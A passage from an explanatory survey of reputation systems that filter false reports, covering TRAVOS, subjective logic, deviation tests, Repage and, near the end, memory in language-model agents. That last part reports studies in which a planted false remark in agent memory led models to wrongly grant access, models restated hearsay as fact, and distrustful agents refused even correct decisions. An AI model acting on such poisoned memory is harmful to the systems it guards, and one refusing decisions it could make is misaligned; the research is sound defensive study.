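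The buyer then shrinks her report towards a state of no information. If E is the rating in the report and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is, the adjusted values are

E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5) and σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289).

With no evidence, the rating is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.289. The buyer converts the adjusted values back into counts and adds them to its own. The table shows what remains of Ada's ten deliveries.

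| Buyer's purchases after similar reports from Ada | Probability that she is accurate | What her report counts for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.5 good, 0.3 bad |
| 7 of 10 went well | 0.54 | 2.1 good, 0.8 bad |
| 70 of 100 went well | 0.97 | 7.3 good, 1.9 bad |
| 2 of 10 went well | 0.01 | Almost nothing |

Ada gains little by exaggerating how much she knows. In the second row, a claim of 1,000 deliveries, 750 of them good, would count for only about nine deliveries. The method doesn't depend on why her reports are unreliable. If sellers treat her better than they treat the buyer, even her honest reports will predict the buyer's experience poorly, and the buyer will learn to discount them.

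Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 informants and 101 sellers, whose true rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Lying informants inverted their ratings, so that 0.8 became 0.2. A buyer who rated every seller 0.5 would have been wrong by about 0.25 on average. When half of the informants lied, TRAVOS had a smaller error than this, and it improved as the buyer gained experience of the informants. When all of them lied, its error was larger than that of the fixed guess, though experience reduced it.

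Teacy and colleagues compared their method with a version of the Beta Reputation System that ignores ratings far from the average. That version did not improve with experience, because it keeps no record of which informants were right. It had a small advantage only when all the informants were honest but imprecise and the buyer had dealt with each of them fewer than ten times. Relying on the average also assumes that most informants are honest. Teacy and colleagues point out that this can fail when nobody has yet dealt with a seller, because the only agents who will report on it are those with a reason to lie.

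Gossip can do harm while an agent is still learning whom to believe. When half of the informants lied and the buyer had only ten past dealings with each, its estimates were temporarily worse if it combined their reports with its own purchases than if it used its purchases alone. The problem disappeared with 20 dealings.

The buyer also learns whether a report was true only if it buys from the seller, so a false accusation that keeps it away never damages Ada's record.

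### The discounting rule of subjective logic

Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* introduced subjective logic, which has a simpler rule for the same job. It represents an opinion of T by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that T is reliable, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. The base rate a is the probability an agent would assign without any evidence. The rating is b + au. The usual conversion from counts turns Ada's eight good deliveries and two bad ones into a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. With a base rate of 1/2, the rating is again 0.75.

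Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, give a version of the discounting rule. If t is the probability that the informant is trustworthy, the buyer's own opinion becomes

b′ = tb, d′ = td and u′ = 1 − t(b + d).

With t = 1/2, the buyer has a belief of 4/12, a disbelief of 1/12 and an uncertainty of 7/12, so its rating of T is 0.625. Complete trust would leave the report unchanged, and complete distrust would turn all of it into uncertainty. With a base rate of 1/2, the rating moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion as in TRAVOS.

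The rule does not determine t. TRAVOS calculates its own probability from past outcomes, while Jøsang and colleagues let the user assign trust in advance and then revise it when sources strongly contradict each other. If two neighbours give Alice opposite advice about her car, at least one is probably unreliable, so she may trust one or both less before combining their advice.

Repeated discounting also weakens a report that has passed through many agents. If each listener trusts the previous speaker at 0.8, only about a third of the original belief and disbelief is left after five steps (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This seems sensible for a rumour, though Jøsang and colleagues call the usefulness of long chains of trust debatable.

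Under both rules, an agent ignores an informant it completely distrusts. *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018) instead has such an agent believe the opposite of what the informant reports. Images in this model range from −1 to 1, and an agent multiplies the informant's image of the target by its own image of the informant. If both are −0.5, the product is +0.25, so criticism from a disliked informant improves the target's standing.

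Reversing a disliked informant's reports would be reasonable if disliked agents always lied. But the agent's image of the informant depends on how the informant treats others, and an unpleasant seller may still give honest reports. An informant who knows it is disliked could also help a friend by criticising that friend. Ignoring a distrusted informant loses some information, but it is much harder to exploit.

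### The deviation test

Sonja Buchegger and Jean-Yves Le Boudec developed their filter for mobile ad-hoc networks, in which wireless devices pass on one another's data without a central operator. Passing on data uses a device's battery, so its owner has a reason to leave it to others. In their protocol, CONFIDANT, each device listens to check whether its neighbours forward what they receive. It routes its data around devices that don't, and ignores their requests. The original version also sent out alarms about such devices, which left it open to false accusations from trusted devices or from several liars acting together.

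*A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) describes the improved system. For each target, an agent records its first-hand evidence, a rating of the target's behaviour that also includes the reports the agent has accepted, and a rating of the target's honesty as an informant. The two ratings are separate because a well-behaved device, like a good seller, may be a poor informant.

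The ratings are counts that fade. Let G and B be the good and bad experiences with a target, both starting at 1, so that the rating is G / (G + B). After a good experience, the agent updates them to

G ← kG + 1 and B ← kB,

and after a bad one it adds the 1 to B instead. The fading factor k is slightly below 1. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggest k = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of observations over which the target's behaviour is likely to stay the same. With k = 0.9, an agent in effect remembers its last ten observations.

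In the deviation test, an agent compares the rating in a report with its own. If the difference is below a set tolerance, the agent adds a small fraction of the reported counts to its own. Otherwise it leaves its rating unchanged. Suppose a buyer has counts of 6 and 2 for T, a rating of 0.75, and the tolerance is 0.5. Ada reports counts of 2 and 8, a rating of 0.2. The difference is 0.55, so the buyer rejects her report. Ben reports counts of 4 and 6, a rating of 0.4. The difference is 0.35, so the buyer accepts his report. If the buyer adds a tenth of Ben's counts, its own become 6.4 and 2.6, and its rating falls to 0.71.

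The buyer also records whether each report passed. If an informant's reports rarely fail, the buyer comes to trust it and accepts its reports without the test. TRAVOS calculates an informant's accuracy by comparing its reports with what happened afterwards, whereas this honesty rating is based on the deviation test, which compares reports with what the buyer already believed. An honest informant therefore looks dishonest when it contradicts a mistaken buyer.

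Buchegger and Le Boudec's system doesn't punish liars, because the first witness to see a target misbehave will also contradict what everyone else believes. Punishing that witness would discourage the reports the system needs most, so an untrusted informant only loses influence.

### Faster detection and false accusations

*Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2003) evaluated the deviation test without honesty ratings. The simulations used 25, 49 or 100 devices on a grid, each of which could watch up to eight neighbours. The share of misbehaving devices and the share of liars were each 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Each run ended when every device had detected all the misbehaving ones.

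| What devices used | Speed of detection | Innocent devices condemned because of lies |
|---|---|---|
| Their own observations | Slowest | None |
| Also others' first-hand records, without a filter | Faster | Many |
| The same, with the deviation test | Faster, and close to the speed with truthful reports when liars were few | Few |
| Also what others had heard | Fastest | Not a valid option, because devices heard their own ratings back |

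In the worst runs, wrongful verdicts fell from roughly 300 without the test to fewer than 20 with it. Reports helped most in large networks, where a device is likely to hear about another long before meeting it. Speed alone is a poor basis for judging these systems, since part of the last option's speed came from double counting.

*A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2003) followed with a more realistic simulation. Devices moved around one square kilometre for 15 minutes, and liars published their records with good and bad reversed. Even when half of the devices lied, listening to others shortened detection time considerably, especially for the last device to find out. With the test and honesty ratings in place, false accusations and false praise hardly increased as the share of liars rose from 10 to 90 per cent.

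The grid simulation provided favourable conditions for the test because good devices behaved well 99 per cent of the time and bad ones misbehaved 99 per cent of the time, which made a reversed record easy to recognise. A buyer choosing between sellers whose true rates of good behaviour are 80 and 70 per cent has a harder task.

### How many lies the test can withstand

*The Impact of Liars on Reputation in Social Networks* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2005) worked out when the deviation test fails. In its model, honest agents and liars talk about one target, whose true rate of good behaviour is θ. A share p of an honest agent's experiences are direct dealings with the target. A share q are reports from liars, who always give the lowest rating, 0. The rest are reports from other honest agents, who pass on their merged ratings. An agent accepts a report if it is within a tolerance Δ of the agent's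 own rating. A report counts for at most ω times as much as a direct experience, and evidence loses weight as it ages.

Suppose first that honest agents reject the lies. Their direct experiences are good with probability θ, so their ratings settle at θ. Honest reports contain the same mix of good and bad, so they keep the ratings there. The liars' rating of 0 differs from the honest agents' ratings by θ, so honest agents continue to reject it as long as Δ is below θ.

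Now suppose that they accept the lies. Good experiences then arrive at a rate of pθ, and experiences of all kinds, again leaving out honest reports, at a rate of p + qω. The rating settles at

pθ / (p + qω).

For agents to go on accepting the lies, this false rating must be no more than Δ away from 0. The same expression is therefore both the false rating and the lowest tolerance at which it can persist. Below it, liars have no lasting effect. From there up to θ, the true and the false rating are both stable, and an agent may settle at either. From θ upwards, only the false rating remains. (A later passage in the paper reverses this last condition, but the theorem and the simulations agree with the order given here.)

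Suppose a seller has θ = 0.8, half of a buyer's experiences are direct, and ω = 1. If liars supply a tenth of all experiences, the false rating and the threshold are both 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.67. If they supply four tenths, both fall to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44.

| Tolerance Δ | Stable ratings when q = 0.1 | Stable ratings when q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.44 |
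| 0.67 to 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.67 | 0.8 or 0.44 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The liars' success depends on how often buyers hear from them compared with how often buyers deal with the seller directly, not on how many honest agents are talking. With a tolerance of 0.5, this seller is safe as long as buyers hear fewer than 0.6 liars' reports per direct dealing. Only a few liars are needed if buyers rarely deal with the seller themselves.

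A tolerance that protects a good seller may not protect a mediocre one. If the seller's true rate is 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.5, a report of 0 always looks plausible. With q = 0.1, only the false rating of 0.33 is stable. The lie does less damage here because the seller's true rate was already low. Conversely, false praise passes most easily when the seller is already good.

Mundinger and Le Boudec derived these formulas by treating all honest agents as having the same rating and averaging out chance. They then simulated the agents individually, with five honest agents, two liars, θ = 0.8 and p = 0.1. The formulas predicted a false rating of 0.2 for this case. Ratings climbed to about 0.8 at a tolerance of 0.15, even from the worst possible start, and fell to about 0.2 at a tolerance of 0.85, even from the best. At a tolerance of 0.4, with fast forgetting, they stayed near one of these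 values for a while and then switched to the other. In some runs, agents held different ratings at the same time, which the formulas leave out, but each rating was near one of the predicted values.

### Passing on only what one has seen

Honest agents in this model don't help one another, because they pass on merged ratings. If the lies have pulled Ada's rating of T down to 0.44, she honestly reports 0.44 and so passes on the effect of the lies. A listener whose rating is also 0.44 adds good and bad counts in the proportion it already has, so its rating doesn't change.

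Mundinger and Le Boudec's second theorem covers agents who report only direct experiences that they have not yet told the listener about. Honest reports then bring in fresh evidence with an average of θ, which counteracts the lies. If r is the share of experiences that are honest reports, and the group is large, the false rating becomes approximately

θ(p + rω) / (p + rω + qω).

The table compares the two practices for a seller with a true rate of 0.8 when agents believe every report. Reports have the same maximum weight as direct experiences.

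| Direct experiences | Liars' reports | Honest reports | Rating if agents pass on merged ratings | Rating if they pass on first-hand evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.56 |

First-hand reports make the most difference in the last row, where agents have little experience of their own and hear mostly from honest informants. In the first two rows, the threshold for the tolerance rises along with the rating, so it is also harder for liars to have a lasting effect. Suppose half of all experiences are direct and the tolerance is 0.6. If honest agents pass on merged ratings, liars have no lasting effect as long as they supply less than a third of the reports. That limit rises to half if honest agents pass on only what they have seen.

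The improvement does not appear in the last row, where the threshold stays at 0.2 under both practices. For tolerances from 0.2 up to 0.6, a strict test can also protect a false belief, because an agent whose rating has already fallen to 0.2 may reject true first-hand reports as implausible and so keep that rating.

Mundinger and Le Boudec also simulated this version, including an extreme case with 100 honest agents and 297 liars. With a tolerance of 0.85 and a report weight of 0.75, the formula predicts a rating of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for merged ratings. The simulated ratings settled close to 0.35, but they settled lower with only three honest agents, because each report then covered about two experiences instead of 99.

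Reports based on few experiences cause a more general problem for the deviation test. Suppose 80 of T's 100 deliveries to Ada were good. If she combines them into one report, the buyer hears 0.8. But if she reports each delivery separately, a buyer with a rating of 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.5 accepts every report of a good delivery and rejects every report of a bad one. The buyer then learns only about the good deliveries, even though Ada reported them all honestly.

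Devices in Buchegger and Le Boudec's system also publish only first-hand evidence. That doesn't entirely prevent double counting, because a device that publishes its whole record every ten seconds sends the same observations repeatedly. In the grid simulation, the researchers tried sending only what had changed since the last meeting. Detection was about as fast, but each device had to remember what it had last received from every other device.

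### Newcomers

A newcomer has no evidence of its own, so it compares every report with a default rating of 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.5, the value in the grid simulation, every possible report passes. With a tolerance of 0.3, the newcomer would reject the most extreme lies but also true reports about sellers with ratings of 0.9 or 0.1, the sellers it most needs to hear about.

If the true and false ratings are both stable, the newcomer's final rating may depend on the order of events. If it hears from several liars before buying anything, its rating of the seller may fall so far that it keeps believing them. It would have rejected the same lies after a few good purchases. A newcomer that can afford a small trial order should therefore probably place one before listening to anybody.

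TRAVOS is more cautious with unknown informants, counting ten deliveries they report as less than one. But a known liar, whose reports count for almost nothing, can gain influence by returning under a new name. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore require identities that agents can't easily change, for example because new ones are hard to obtain.

### Targets that change

A true report about a target that has changed looks the same as a lie. Suppose a buyer has made 100 purchases from T, 90 of them good, and T then loses its best staff and delivers only one part in ten on time. Other customers report a rating of 0.1. The buyer's own rating is 0.89, so if it tolerates a difference of at most 0.5, it rejects their reports and lowers its trust in them as informants. If the buyer never discounts old purchases, it must receive about 50 bad deliveries itself before it starts to believe them.

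Designers mainly respond by having the system forget old evidence. If the buyer's counts fade by a tenth with each purchase, four bad deliveries are enough. But fast forgetting makes ratings less steady, as it did in BLADE. In Mundinger and Le Boudec's simulations, ratings could jump between the true and the false value. Buchegger and Le Boudec used a factor of 0.999 in their wireless simulation. That suits a device that can observe thousands of transmissions, but a buyer makes too few purchases for the counts to fade much.

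TRAVOS assumes that behaviour doesn't change, so an informant who truthfully praised a seller before it got worse may appear to have been wrong. Teacy and colleagues left this problem for later work.

Buchegger and Le Boudec also want forgetting to give a second chance to a target that everyone avoids, so their system lets the counts fade even when there is nothing to observe. But fading multiplies the good and bad counts by the same factor, which leaves the rating unchanged. The target's next good act will carry more weight, though another agent must first deal with the target or observe it.

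### Patient liars

The liars in Mundinger and Le Boudec's theorem always report the worst possible rating. A cleverer liar would report a rating just close enough to the listener's to be accepted. Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that such a lie has little effect because it differs only slightly from what the listener already believes, is given a low weight and soon fades.

This is a good answer for a single lie, but less so for a steady supply. If liars always report exactly Δ below the listener's current rating, the reasoning behind the theorem gives a stable rating of

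θ − (qω/p)Δ,

provided the result is at least Δ. For the seller with θ = 0.8, with p = 0.5, q = 0.1, ω = 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, this is 0.7. Crude liars would have had no lasting effect at all. With q = 0.4, patient liars can lead the rating down until even the worst report passes, and it settles at 0.44. A tolerance of 0.2 would limit the fall to 0.76 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, but it would also shut out more true news.

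In the grid simulation, liars who made good devices look only slightly worse did not get any of them condemned. This fits the calculation, because a device that almost always behaves well can lose some of its rating and still be far from the threshold for misbehaviour. A seller competing with others of similar quality would lose customers much sooner. Buchegger and Le Boudec planned to add ageing to the simulation to counter lies that slowly ruin a target's rating.

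A liar can also tell the truth until others trust it. In the 2004 system, it can do this without any knowledge of its own, by repeating what it hears and presenting it as first-hand evidence. Once listeners trust it, its reports no longer have to pass the test. Buchegger and Le Boudec reply that trust fades, so recent lies affect it more than older truthful reports, and that the liar's truthful reports have strengthened the ratings it later wants to change.

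How well the first reply works depends on the fading factor. Suppose an informant has a long and perfect record, and listeners trust it as long as failed reports make up less than a quarter of its weighted record. With a factor of 0.9, it loses their trust after three lies. With a factor of 0.999, as in the wireless simulation, it could tell more than 280 lies before losing their trust. The second reply doesn't help while the liar is trusted, because listeners accept its reports however much these differ from the listeners' own ratings.

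Designers could remove this weakness by testing every report, whoever it comes from. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2006), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, mention simulations in which the deviation test performed nearly as well without the honesty ratings. But then a buyer who thinks well of T could no longer learn from even its most reliable informant that T has suddenly started cheating, and would find out only after losing some money to T.

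## Storing experience and hearsay separately

No filter stops every false report, and a buyer may find out only months later that an informant was lying. The buyer can then remove that informant's reports from its opinion, but only if it can still tell which part of the opinion came from them. Agents that keep only a running summary, like those in Enßlin and colleagues' simulation, cannot do this.

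### What a merged rating cannot undo

Suppose a buyer has bought four parts from T, and three were good. Ada tells the buyer about ten purchases from T, nine of them bad. Ben tells it about five, one of them bad. The buyer believes both and adds their counts to its own.

| Evidence about T | Good | Bad | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own purchases | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ada's report | 1 | 9 | 0.17 |
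| Ben's report | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| All three together | 8 | 11 | 0.43 |
| Everything except Ada's report | 7 | 2 | 0.73 |

The buyer then learns that Ada competes with T and made up her report. If the buyer stored only the totals, 8 and 11, it can't work out what they would have been without it. It can keep the rating of 0.43, which makes T look worse than a seller it knows nothing about, or it can start again from 0.5 and lose the evidence from its own four purchases. It also can't tell another buyer how much of the rating comes from its own dealings.

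A buyer that keeps one record of its own purchases and another of everything it has heard can discard the second and go back to 0.67, but it then loses Ben's report as well. To remove only Ada's, the buyer needs a separate entry for each report, and each entry also needs a date if old evidence fades. If counts fade by a tenth with every new experience, Ada's nine bad purchases would count as only 4.8 after six more experiences, so subtracting nine would overcorrect. If the one bad purchase Ben reported was really Ada's story, the buyer can remove it only if it knows where Ben got it.

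### From contract to reputation in Repage

Repage, the program by Sabater and colleagues, keeps a separate entry for each piece of information and links it to the entries it rests on. When one entry changes, the program recalculates those that depend on it. Small units called detectors monitor for new entries and derive conclusions from them, and the results build up in five levels.

The lowest level holds contracts, their fulfilments, and communications from other agents. A contract might require T to deliver a gearbox within a week, and its fulfilment might record that the gearbox arrived on the ninth day. Communications include Ada's statement that she thinks T is very good and Carl's statement that people call T a cheat.

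At the second level, one detector combines a contract and its fulfilment into an outcome, which includes the buyer's evaluation of how well T kept the agreement. Another turns each communication into "valued information" by weighting it by the buyer's image of the informant.

The third level deals only with hearsay. It puts images that informants have communicated, like Ada's, into a shared evaluation, and reputations they have communicated, like Carl's, into a shared voice.

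At the fourth level, outcomes and shared evaluations together produce a candidate image of T, while the shared voice produces a candidate reputation. A candidate is provisional because the evidence is either insufficient or conflicting. It becomes a full image or reputation once its strength passes a threshold.

The top level records contradictions, which Sabater and colleagues call cognitive dissonance, and certainties, on which the agent relies completely. A bad purchase from a seller whom trusted informants had praised counts as a contradiction, but a good image alongside a bad reputation does not. When there is a contradiction, a unit called the analyzer generates ways to settle it, such as asking more informants or placing an order, and the agent's planner decides whether any of them is worth doing.

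An image in Repage therefore draws on both first-hand evidence and what others have said they believe. The program's fourth level separates image from reputation, but it does not separate experience from hearsay. The first-hand part of an image can still be recovered, because the outcomes stay in memory with their links.

### The arithmetic of an evaluation

In Repage, an evaluation consists of five numbers that add up to 1, one each for very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good. For example, {0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0} is a mostly very bad evaluation. A sixth number, the strength, measures how firmly the agent holds the evaluation and has no upper limit. The strength of a direct experience is proportional to what the agent invested, which in a market is the price. Because strength is stored separately, a buyer can believe firmly that a seller is moderately good, or tentatively that a seller is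 excellent.

When a report comes in, Repage leaves its content alone and scales only its strength. Sabater and colleagues give the example of an informant whom the agent evaluates as {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0}: one fifth bad, one fifth neutral and three fifths good. The program multiplies the five numbers by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results and divides by 5:

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.48.

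The informant's report that a seller is {0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5} keeps its five numbers but only 48 per cent of its strength. By the same formula, reports would keep 80 per cent of their strength if they came from a wholly "very good" informant, 40 per cent from a wholly neutral one and none from a wholly "very bad" one, so no hearsay enters at full strength. The formula leaves out how firmly the agent holds its opinion of the informant, so a first impression counts as much as a settled judgement.

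To combine two evaluations a and b, Repage multiplies them level by level and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 again:

cᵢ = aᵢbᵢ / (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ + a₅b₅).

Sabater and colleagues preferred multiplying evaluations to averaging them because multiplying by an evaluation with no information, {0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2}, correctly leaves the other evaluation unchanged. Averaging the same evaluation with a firm "very good" would reduce the result to 60 per cent very good.

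Multiplication fails when every level has a zero in at least one of the two evaluations, because all the products are then zero. Repage avoids this by first moving each evaluation towards the uninformative one, with weaker evaluations moving further. It converts strength to a scale from 0 to 1 with the arctangent function. The table uses (2/π) arctan s for this conversion, and combines the informant's report, which has an original strength of 1, with a completely satisfactory purchase, which has a strength of 2.

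| | Very bad | Bad | Neutral | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report as received | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Report adjusted for its strength, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Purchase adjusted for its strength, 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Combined | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Multiplying reports together also gives more weight to a rating when several reports agree on it, which is reasonable if the reports are independent but not if they are copies. The adjusted report on its own puts 57 per cent of the weight on "good" and "very good". If five equally reliable informants each passed on that one story as their own view, the combined figure would be 95 per cent. With separate entries, the buyer can see that five agents told it the same thing, but not that four of them heard it from the fifth.

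### How an informant's standing changes

When Repage compares an informant's opinion of T with the buyer's own image of T, it takes into account how far apart the two evaluations are on the scale. By the paper's measure, "good" and "very good" differ by 1, while "very bad" and "very good" differ by 4. The result, called a confirmation, usually affects the buyer's image of the informant less than an outcome does, because neither the informant's report nor the buyer's image of T is an objective fact.

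Because of the links, a change in Ada's standing as an informant changes the strength of everything she has told the buyer. If the buyer decides she is a wholly bad informant, her reports drop to zero strength and stop affecting its image of T, so the buyer doesn't need to subtract anything.

The links can also create a loop. A good purchase improves the buyer's image of T, which confirms the informant who praised T. That gives the praise more weight, which improves the image of T again. Repage limits this loop by passing on a change only if it is large enough. The threshold doesn't remove a subtler circularity, in which the buyer checks the informant's report against an image that the report helped to form. A stricter program could check the report against outcomes alone, but it would then learn about informants only from their reports on sellers the buyer had tried.

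### Two situations in Repage and ReGreT

Sabater and colleagues compare their program with ReGreT, an earlier system that calculates "direct trust" from the agent's own dealings and "witness reputation" from what informants say. ReGreT weights each report by the informant's credibility, which depends on the accuracy of earlier reports and on the social relations between the agents involved.

In their first situation, six agents disagree about an informant, and the buyer settles the matter with a small order. Both systems start with a default opinion of the informant, revise it as the six opinions arrive, and end with a favourable view of the seller. The final numbers are very similar, but only Repage keeps the intermediate steps, so the agent can examine how it reached its view.

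In the second situation, the buyer has had a couple of successful dealings with T, and four informants then say that T has a bad reputation. Repage stores a good image of T and a bad reputation separately. ReGreT can also keep these apart at first, since it counts the purchases towards direct trust and the reports towards witness reputation. But if other informants then give their own opinions of T, ReGreT adds these to the same witness reputation, so the buyer can no longer tell whether four agents think T cheats or have heard that it does.

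ReGreT therefore loses less information than a merged rating, because it still separates experience from hearsay, although it mixes two kinds of hearsay. The two situations were also constructed to illustrate Repage, and they don't show that buyers with Repage choose better sellers. The market simulations described earlier came closer to testing that, but both groups of agents they compared used Repage, and differed in whether they could pass on reputations.

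Storing experience and hearsay separately takes more storage and computation than keeping one merged rating, where the buyer records a purchase by adding 1 to a count. With separate records, one purchase from T may change the buyer's image of T, then its opinion of everyone who has reported on T, and then the strength of everything else those informants have said. If 20 informants have each reported on 50 sellers, a single purchase could make the buyer revise 20 opinions of informants and reweigh 1,000 reports.

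Repage also depends on Sabater and colleagues' stated assumption that an agent always knows what type of evaluation it has, even when the evaluation itself is vague. Under this assumption, an agent never mistakes hearsay for its own experience, or a rumour for an opinion that an identified agent holds.

### When everything arrives as text

That assumption is safe in a program whose designer has given every piece of information a type. But an agent built on a language model takes in everything as text, so the same words, "The part from T came late", could be its own note about an order, a message from Ada, or a guess it made last week.

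People also confuse what others told them with what they saw, and a claim from a source they distrusted can still influence them after they have forgotten the source. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in language-model agents with lasting memory in social settings.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models remember which words were their own. Six open-weight models, from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, worked through pairs of words. For some pairs the user supplied both words, and for others the model made up the second. When the question of who had supplied the word came straight away, the models recognised their own words every time. When it came only after a whole block of pairs, they did much worse:

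| | User's words attributed correctly | Model's own words attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback after each answer | 57% | 57% |

The two columns average about 57 per cent in both rows, and guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models could barely tell the sources apart. After the delay, they were as confident when wrong as when right. Without feedback, they mostly leaned towards answering "the user", and one misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. An agent with this bias might guess that T is unreliable and later remember the guess as something a customer had said. However, these were fairly small models, and single words are easier to confuse than a story about a seller.

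Sharing memories directly makes attribution even harder. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), models received another participant's memory as internal data instead of text, and had to answer whether someone else's memory had been inserted into theirs. A Qwen model answered yes in 1 per cent of cases when nothing was inserted, 96 per cent when its partner's memory was inserted, and 94 per cent when a copy of its own memory was inserted. It could therefore detect an insertion but could not tell whose memory it was.

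Following a chain of informants is a different skill, and models vary widely in it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on chains in which a witness tells a second source, who tells a third, and so on for up to six steps. The models had to label each source's knowledge as direct observation, testimony from the witness, or hearsay. Four models made no mistakes. Five others mislabeled hearsay as testimony in at least one version of the task. One of these, GPT-4o-mini, did so for 41 of 60 relayed reports even when it had a list of who told whom.

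### Memory software that removes the doubt

Many agents don't keep the original text of a conversation. Their memory products extract "facts" from it and store those instead. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) describes experiments with such products that come close to gossip, because the stored claim is about a third person. An agent decides whether to grant requests for access to a computer system. A passing remark that Alice was promoted to administrator goes into its memory, though she has only a viewer's rights.

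In every test, two products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the remark into an unqualified statement that Alice was an administrator. A simple store that kept each message word for word never did. Kwon then put differently worded notes directly into the agent's instructions to see what it responded to.

| Wording of the false note | Requests wrongly granted, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
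| The same, "a user states" | 47–81% |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 81% |
| Alice is "reportedly" an admin | 68–81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" Alice is an admin | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

The exact percentages depend on the mix of requests, so the differences between the rows matter more. The agents responded to how confident the note sounded and hardly at all to where it came from. "Reportedly" had almost no effect, much as "allegedly" did little to protect people's image in the research Dolan describes. When gpt-4o-mini and Llama granted a request based on a claim marked "reportedly", they usually restated the claim as fact in their reasons. Claude Sonnet nearly always noted that the claim was unverified but granted the request anyway.

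Adding an "unverified" tag to the stored fact helped only partly. With mem0, the five models still wrongly granted 28 to 52 per cent of requests, compared with 72 per cent without the tag. Telling the agents not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. Kwon had more success instructing the extracting model to preserve the speaker's doubt. This reduced wrongly granted requests from 45 to 10 per cent, and agents still acted on statements that were certain.

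The instruction doesn't protect against a liar who sounds certain from the start, so the agent needs a second source. When Kwon also gave three of the models a reliable directory to consult, they made no wrong decisions and didn't need to refuse any. A buyer's own purchase record could be used to check reports about T, as long as the memory software hasn't merged the record with the reports.

### Memories with separate compartments

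Some newer systems divide the memory. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes one with four parts: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, its opinions, and neutral summaries of people and things. Each opinion has a confidence between 0 and 1, which rises by a fixed amount when a new fact supports the opinion, falls by the same amount when a fact weakens it, and falls by twice that amount when a fact contradicts it.

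On LongMemEval, a 500-question test of memory for long conversations, a small open model answered 83.6 per cent of the questions correctly with Hindsight and 39.0 per cent when given the whole conversation as plain text. With larger models, Hindsight reached 91.4 per cent. But the questions are about what users said and did, not about what one agent has heard about another.

The compartments are poorly divided for handling gossip. The paper's example of a world fact is that Alice works at Google, which the agent presumably knows because somebody told it. Ada's statement that T delivers late could be stored in the same compartment, since the record has no field for the speaker. The rule for updating opinions also doesn't check whether new facts are independent. With a step of 0.1, five retellings of Ada's story could raise confidence in the opinion that T is unreliable from 0.5 to 1. Hindsight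 also consults its opinions and summaries before the raw facts and writes new opinions back into memory, as *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes, so an early mistake could influence later ones.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated workplace chats, where it matters who said what. Hindsight had the highest average score, 46.0 per cent. BM25, an old keyword search method run on the original messages, scored 43.2 per cent and beat the four other agent memory systems. On questions about decisions that had changed, Hindsight scored 17.8 per cent and mem0 only 4.7 per cent. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary search-based agent had failed. Still, most errors happened because the system never found the relevant message. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the systems store conversations.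 The systems were designed for a single user and tend to resolve conflicting statements by replacing the older one, even though the statements may come from two people who disagree.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what gossip requires. It keeps every message word for word with its speaker and time, and separately stores the conclusions drawn from them, with links back to the messages. A new version of a conclusion never overwrites an old one. Each conclusion names both a source and an "owner", the person it is about. If Alice believes that Bob has agreed to something, Alice is the source and Bob the owner, so the system can later look up Alice's view of Bob in particular.

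On GroupMemBench, it scored 47.9 per cent with one language model, against 44.6 per cent for keyword search, and 42.7 per cent with another, against 46.2 per cent. These overall scores don't separately measure how well it handles one person's evaluation of another. Two fields are also too few for much gossip. If Carl says that Alice thinks Bob cheats, Carl is the informant, Alice the evaluator and Bob the target, and a later reader would have to go back to Carl's message to work out who is who.

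### Rules for an agent that hears gossip

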